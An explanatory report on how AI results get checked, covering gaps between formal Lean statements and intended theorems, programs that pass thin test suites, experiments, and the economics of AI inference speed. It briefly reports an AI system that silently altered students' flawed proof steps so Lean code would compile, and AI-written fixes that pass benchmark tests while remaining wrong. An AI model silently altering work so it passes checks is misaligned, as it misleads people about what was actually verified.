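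A later release also combined checked and unchecked results. In six papers from December 2026, OpenAI describes four-dimensional spaces that match a sphere topologically but have a different smooth structure, so calculus works differently on them. One such space would disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) says that, according to a public build report, Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. OpenAI also argues in the papers that there are infinitely many such spaces, which the accepted proof does not cover.

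### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean certifies the formal statement, which may not be what the mathematician meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as an interval with its endpoints, reaches a maximum. Lean accepts three versions of it as well-formed statements. The first, which is correct, states that there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y. The second swaps the order, stating that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as large as at y, which is trivially true because x can be the same point as y. The third leaves out the condition that the set contains at least one point, which makes the theorem false.

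If a mistake makes a theorem false, searching for a proof wastes compute because none exists. It is more dangerous for a mistake to make the theorem easier, because this can lead to a valid proof of the wrong claim.

Several studies have measured how common such mistakes are. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), most human reviewers judged 47 of 59 AI-written statements faithful to the original. Only some of the other 12 failed to compile. Human-written statements also contain mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that AI models found mistakes in 11 of its 50 statements, which had been written and reviewed by hand. It also notes that contributors to Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements, had merged 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that 16 problems in a widely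 used benchmark had no solution as formally stated and that others were easier than the originals.

Translation can also hide the error that a check should find. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system corrected it so that the Lean code would compile. Lean then checked a claim that the student had not made. Lean's kernel may accept almost no invalid proofs, but the complete system silently repaired about 10% of the incorrect steps.

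Searching many open problems increases the risk, because faulty statements are often easier to prove. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 conjectures have faulty statements, and that an agent solves 60% of those and 10% of the rest. It solves 30 faulty conjectures and 95 correct ones, so 24% of its successes are proofs of the wrong claim, although only 5% of the statements were faulty. A larger budget does not remove these cases. Adamczewski rechecked Opus 4.8's proofs with a second program, which rejected five of the 147 because of an unusual defect in the Lean statements and accepted two others that the first program had not finished checking.

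To reduce the risk, Tsoukalas and colleagues required their agent to prove that each OEIS definition gave the right first few terms before it tried the conjecture. They also reviewed by hand the statements of the conjectures it solved. For two Erdős problems, a proof showed that the word "density" was ambiguous, and the agent solved both again after the wording was corrected.

Reviewing a statement can be a large job. Xena describes the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which no one is known to have checked carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a mistake in them would probably have made it false.

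*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how the AI system Aristotle found a Lean proof for a problem whose published wording was vague. Lean could confirm the proof, but people had to decide whether it answered the question Erdős had in mind.

### Programs that pass their tests

Running a program on an input gives a definite result, but tests normally cover only a few inputs. Suppose a program has to sort a list, and the tests use [3, 1, 2] and [5, 4]. A program that also deletes repeated numbers passes both tests, but it turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2].

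Iyengar found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed HumanEval's short test lists. Larger test suites have similar gaps. SWE-bench counts a fix as correct if it passes the test files that the developers changed for their own fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that these files may not cover everything a new fix affects. In one example from SymPy, a mathematics program, an AI-written fix passed the tests but did not raise an error that the developers' version correctly raised.

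Adding varied tests lowers the false-positive rate, but tests can rarely cover every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. A formal proof can cover all of them. *Eureka* lets users submit a precise specification in Lean and receive a program with a proof that it meets the specification. The specification can still leave something out. If it requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

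Numerical tests in mathematics have a related weakness. The number e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of a whole number but is not one. Adamczewski notes that some benchmarks of open problems rely on numerical evidence, and that the makers of one benchmark removed two problems in July 2026 because the checking programs were not reliable enough.

### Experiments and claims without a quick test

An experiment can supply a fact that the model lacks, but its false-positive rate is rarely close to zero. Suppose an AI system proposes drugs, 1% of which work, and a trial gives a positive result for 80% of the effective drugs and 5% of the useless ones. Only 14% of the drugs with positive results work. If the system proposes ten times as many drugs, the trials find ten times as many good ones, but still only 14% of the drugs with positive results work.

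A second trial with new patients raises it to 72% if its chance errors are independent of the first trial's. Analysing the same data again doesn't have this effect. A design flaw, such as a faulty instrument, may affect both trials.

Each trial also takes time, which faster thinking may not shorten. A model can propose a thousand drugs in a day, but finding out whether one prevents heart attacks over ten years takes ten years. Doctors often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. That result supports a narrower claim, because a drug may lower blood pressure without preventing heart attacks.

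Policy claims are harder to test because a government usually cannot try two policies on the same country at once. If unemployment falls after a tax cut, it might have fallen anyway. Comparisons with other regions help, but analysts have to judge which regions are similar enough.

A forecast can be checked once its outcome is known, but one outcome is weak evidence about whether the stated probability was right. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 20 independent events a 70% chance, between 10 and 18 of them will usually happen. It takes many such events to judge the forecaster's skill, and even then the next question may be of a different kind.

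Ethical claims often have no agreed test. In an argument about how to divide scarce medicines, a model can check the arithmetic and whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But no program or experiment can settle whether younger patients should have priority, so more attempts produce more arguments that people still have to judge.

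## How fast AI systems can think and what speed alone achieves

Faster hardware doesn't change the tokens a model produces, so any improvement in its answers must come from how the system uses the time saved. The amount of time saved depends on the hardware and on how much of the work is thinking.

### What sets the time per token

A language model usually runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. For every token, a GPU reads the model's weights from memory and does about two operations with each one, a multiplication and an addition. It works through the layers in order because each layer needs the output of the one before. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a simple formula for a model on one GPU:

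time per token = the larger of (size of weights / memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × batch size / arithmetic speed).

Memory bandwidth is how many bytes the GPU can read per second. The batch size is how many requests it generates the next token for at the same time. The formula ignores the time spent rereading earlier text, which matters in long conversations.

*How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (Steinhardt, 2022) works through an example with 16 matrices that take up half a gigabyte. An Nvidia A100 GPU needs 330 microseconds to read them but only 1.6 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one request, so its processing cores are idle more than 99% of the time. The GPU can use the matrices for many requests once it has read them. With a batch of 256 requests, the whole calculation takes about 400 microseconds, so each user waits about a fifth longer while the GPU does 256 times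 as much work.

Companies therefore prefer large batches. *Token economics* (jianyuh, 2026) compares the process to a train that leaves about every 20 milliseconds, carrying one token for each of 2,000 to 3,000 requests. The interval is close to the time a GPU takes to read its entire memory once, about 15 milliseconds for Nvidia's Rubin. At that interval, each request receives about 50 tokens a second.

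### Trading users for speed

An operator can make each chain of thought faster by dividing a layer among more GPUs and serving fewer users at once. Steinhardt's method cuts each weight matrix into square blocks and gives each GPU one block. With blocks of m × m numbers and a batch of b requests, each GPU does about 2m²b operations per matrix.

Suppose the operator divides both m and b by k. Each GPU then has 1/k³ as much arithmetic to do, but it works only 1/k as efficiently because reading and communication take up more of its time. The calculation therefore takes 1/k² as long. If k is 5, each user's tokens arrive 25 times as fast. The model now occupies 25 times as many GPUs and serves a fifth as many users, so each GPU produces a fifth as many tokens per second.

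Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) used this rule in a forecast. He took human thinking speed to be 380 words a minute and predicted that models in 2030 would be about five times as fast, with a range from half to 20 times human speed. Giving up four-fifths of the throughput could raise the speed from five to 125 times human speed. At his rate of 1.33 tokens per word, that is an increase from about 42 to 1,050 tokens a second.

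The rule fails when communication between chips becomes the main delay. GPUs that share a layer have to combine their partial results before the next step, and each exchange takes some time no matter how little data they send. Steinhardt mentioned this limit but left it out of the calculation. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* identifies it as a main reason companies do not serve models much faster.

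Erdil's formula for n GPUs with suitably large batches adds the delay to the reading time:

time per token = 2 × layers × exchanges per layer × delay × (√n − 1) + size of weights / (n × memory bandwidth).

Adding GPUs shortens the reading time but lengthens the communication time. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights, on Nvidia H100 GPUs. It assumes four exchanges per layer and a delay of one microsecond.

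| GPUs | Communication | Reading weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 ms | 10.6 ms | 90 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 160 |

Token generation is fastest with 26 GPUs, and adding more makes each token take longer. These speeds are theoretical maximums for short texts, and real services are slower.

Larger models are slower too. Erdil finds that, as a rough rule, speed falls with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large generates text about half as fast. Google's PaLM models fit this well, with best times of 4 milliseconds per token at 8 billion parameters, 13 at 62 billion and 32 at 540 billion. Doubling the memory bandwidth raises the speed by only about 26%.

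Speculative decoding avoids part of the delay. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one parallel pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. This saves time because the large model would otherwise have to generate those tokens one at a time. Epoch AI reports that the method can double the speed of large models at no extra cost and with no loss of quality.

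### Speeds in 2026

Standard services for leading models generate roughly 50 to 80 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis measured the speeds of Claude Fable 5.1 (*Claude Fable 5.1*) and GPT-6 Astra. The figure for DeepSeek comes from *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*.

Specialised chips can run models more than ten times as fast as typical GPU services. Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate that keep memory next to the processing cores, which reduces the time spent reading the model's weights. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports an independent measurement in which the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 ran 6.7 times as fast on this hardware as on the next-fastest GPU service, and 23 times as fast as on the median one. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announces a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 14 times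 the standard speed.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | May 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, standard | 78 | August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 (OpenAI's figure) | August 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, standard | 62 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, standard | 54 | September 2026 |

By Steinhardt's conversion, GPT-6 Astra writes at about six times the speed of human thought, GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 90 times and Kimi K2.6 at almost 120 times. The fastest services have therefore nearly reached the higher speed he forecast for 2030, although the comparison is rough because models divide text into tokens differently.

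Companies also sell faster service for the same model, and the price has dropped. In February 2026, Anthropic charged six times the normal price to run Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the speed (Willison, 2026, *Claude: Speed up responses with fast mode*). By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the normal price, or $80 instead of $40 per million output tokens. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a standard speed of 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5, released earlier in 2026, so its fast mode should reach about 130 tokens a second.

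In notes on a lecture by the chip designer Reiner Pope, Solmaz attributes the higher price mainly to smaller batches. Under Steinhardt's rule, running 2.5 times faster should cost about 1.6 times as much per token. The November price is much closer to this than the February price, though prices also depend on demand and profit margins.

Anthropic's *Fast mode* states that the faster service keeps the same quality because it runs the same model. Other fast services use a smaller or less capable model. Goedecke tried one in OpenAI's coding tool Codex and did not find it useful, arguing that an agent's value depends much more on making few mistakes than on its speed.

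### Splitting one chain into branches

Some ideas in a chain of thought do not depend on one another, so a model can explore them at the same time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parason*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this. The model writes a list of branches, the software runs each as a separate call, and the main chain continues with all the results.

Some branches of reasoning are subtasks, such as calculating two distances that a geometry problem needs, and others are trials of competing ideas. In a puzzle that asks for 24 using the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10, one trial might be 9 + 9 + 10 − 6, which makes 22, and another 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9, which works. On Humanity's Last Exam, trials made up 51–76% of the steps that could run in parallel in each of nine models' reasoning.

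On the six hardest problems of the 2024 AIME, the trained model wrote an average of 50,300 tokens, about 1.7 times the 29,000 on the longest path through the branches. Running the branches in parallel cut the average time from 716 to 487 seconds, a speed-up of about 1.5 times.

These ratios overstate how much sooner a user gets an answer, because the model also learned to write more. On three mathematics tests, the longest path averaged 14,100 tokens before reinforcement learning and 15,700 in the version with the strongest reward for trials. The total number of tokens rose by about half, and accuracy rose from 78.3% to 80.4%. The branches mainly let the model do more thinking in slightly more time. When the researchers also penalized long paths, one version's longest path averaged 13,200 tokens, and its accuracy was 79.4%.

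The benefit was clearest under a tight token limit. With at most 2,048 tokens on the longest path, the best version solved 34.7% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 16.8% before reinforcement learning. With 24,576 tokens, the scores were 75.7% and 70.2%. Some of this improvement may come from the additional training rather than the branching, since the comparison does not separate their effects.

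### Whether speed can replace intelligence

Gwern Branwen argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that text generation is still far from its physical limits. In one example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters ran on Cerebras hardware at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a task in about 1.5 seconds. Gwern thinks enough money and engineering might cut this to 10 milliseconds. Developers could design programming languages that need fewer tokens, compress a written chain of thought into a few passes, and build a model's weights directly into a chip. The 10-millisecond figure is a guess that depends on many improvements working together, and some of them change the model, so they could also affect its accuracy.

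Gwern also argues that speed, accuracy and intelligence can partly substitute for one another. A simple robot hand with a fast camera can always win at rock-paper-scissors by reacting to the opponent's move before it is complete. A trader who is a nanosecond faster can take most of the profitable trades. Ten fast copies of a small model, with another to pick the best answer, might match a model ten times the size.

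In the first two examples, acting before an opponent is enough to win, but finishing a proof sooner does not make it correct. The ten copies use speed to make more attempts, which helps only if the copies make different mistakes and the system can recognize a good answer. Gwern acknowledges that redundant attempts limit this method and suggests training the copies to be more diverse.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online post written when the H100 was Nvidia's latest chip, argues that a single processor cycle does very little useful work. It therefore rejects the argument that AI must think millions of times faster than people because processors run at about a billion cycles a second and neurons fire at most about 100 times. One matrix multiplication that uses a GPU efficiently takes at least 100 microseconds, and a typical large model needs about 200 of them in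 sequence for each token. That adds up to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

The post recommends comparing throughput, the total computation per second. It estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, which would be enough to run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. A commenter on the post adds that better tokens usually take longer, as with GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5. Another recalls that chess programs on ordinary computers in 1997 needed far more time to match the best human players.

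The limit of 50 tokens a second applies only if operators want to use GPUs efficiently. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, runs at up to 750 tokens a second on different hardware, which supports Gwern's claim that there was room to improve. But tokens per second is still a poor way to compare the abilities of different models, because a larger model may accomplish more with each token. Throughput is better for estimating how much work a system can do, though it does not measure how soon the system can finish a problem whose steps must be done in order.

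One commenter estimated that a chip with a separate circuit for every connection in a model could run the model about a million times faster than a brain, but would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an ordinary GPU. Another objected that signals would take too long to cross that much silicon. The first commenter also thought such speed would have been useless at the time, because models soon made serious errors or got stuck in loops. Steinhardt similarly describes a fast model as a "sped-up worker" whose strengths and weaknesses differ from a human's.

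### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that does not get faster limits the benefit of speeding up the rest. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, of which a fraction f is thinking. If thinking becomes s times as fast, it takes f/s, while the remaining 1 − f stays the same. The whole project therefore speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

A 100-day project might involve 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes 100 times as fast, it takes 0.8 days and the project takes 20.8 days, which is 4.8 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the project would take 20 days, so faster thinking alone can make the project at most five times as fast.

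| Speed-up of thinking | Length of project | Speed-up of project |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 52 days | 1.9 times |
| 14 times | 25.7 days | 3.9 times |
| 100 times | 20.8 days | 4.8 times |
| Unlimited | 20 days | 5 times |

The formula assumes that the experiments stay the same. A system with much more time to think might plan them better and need fewer. If this reduced the waiting to 10 days, the project with hundredfold faster thinking would take 10.8 days and go about nine times as fast. More thinking can therefore still help when waiting is the main delay, but only by changing which experiments people run.

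Human checking can also become the slow part. Steinhardt guessed that a model in 2030 would work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to correct or restart it. At five times human speed, a person would have to step in every few hours. If that interval were four hours, it would shrink to about ten minutes at 125 times human speed. A project that kept its human reviewers would then spend most of its time waiting for them, unless automatic checks replaced some of the reviews.

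### Limits on parallel research

A laboratory that automates research can also run many more AI researchers at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), published by Epoch AI, argues mainly that doubling the number of researchers may only produce the same work twice. In standard economic models, each extra researcher can add less than the last, but enough researchers could still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell objects that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing.

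Trammell therefore adds a second limit, called parallelization technology, which covers the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. The useful amount of research is

effective research = min(research inputs, amount that can work in parallel).

If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but can coordinate the work of only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing until its methods improve. Better software for managing teams of agents would raise that limit, and so would an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many factory designs at once.

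The effect over time depends on how fast this limit rises once better AI produces ever more AI researchers:

- If it rises at least as fast as research inputs, progress accelerates as the standard models predict.
- If it rises faster than technology in general but more slowly than research inputs, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may increase the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

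In this model, more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, while faster chips also shorten each experiment that consists of computation, such as a training run. AI copies may coordinate more easily than people because they start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately, but they also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

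Trammell thinks there were usually too few researchers in the past to reach the limit on useful parallel work, so past growth in research cannot show how low that limit is. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, for a fixed period and measuring the group size at which extra agents begin to duplicate work. Until someone runs such tests, his model shows how a limit on parallel work would matter, but not whether it would delay progress by weeks or decades.

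### When speed improves checking

Under a deadline, a faster system can use more tokens. If accuracy rises by g percentage points for every tenfold increase in the token budget, a system that thinks s times as fast gains

g × log₁₀(s).

A twentyfold speed-up gives 1.3g, since the base-10 logarithm of 20 is about 1.3. McFadyen and colleagues found an average gain of 11.7 points per tenfold increase on FrontierMath, so the speed-up would add about 15 points there. It would add only 1.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro. A fast mode that runs at 2.5 times the normal speed would give 0.4g.

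These gains last only while the curve is still rising. If accuracy levels off at five times the original token budget, a twentyfold speed-up gains only 0.7g. The calculation also assumes that the system spends all its time thinking, but agents often have to wait for programs to run. A verifier can also benefit from faster thinking if longer checks catch more errors, as they did for gpt-oss-20B on Hard2Verify.

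Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and urgent work, and standard speed for long, unsupervised tasks. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* lists security incident response as one intended use. In this kind of work, speed can allow more rounds of testing and repair, each of which gives the model new external evidence.

Suppose a shop's payment system has failed and an agent has 30 minutes to repair it. In each attempt, the agent writes 6,000 tokens and then runs tests for one minute. At 50 tokens a second, an attempt takes three minutes, so the agent completes 10 attempts. At 750 tokens a second, writing takes eight seconds and an attempt takes 68 seconds, so the agent completes 26. Writing is 15 times as fast, but the agent gets only 2.6 times as many attempts because the tests still take a minute.

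If each round has an independent 10% chance of producing a correct repair, and only correct repairs pass the tests, the chance of success rises from 65% to 94%. If the tests miss a fault, writing faster only makes the agent submit a bad repair sooner. Without the deadline, the slower agent could complete 26 rounds in 78 minutes and have the same 94% chance of success.
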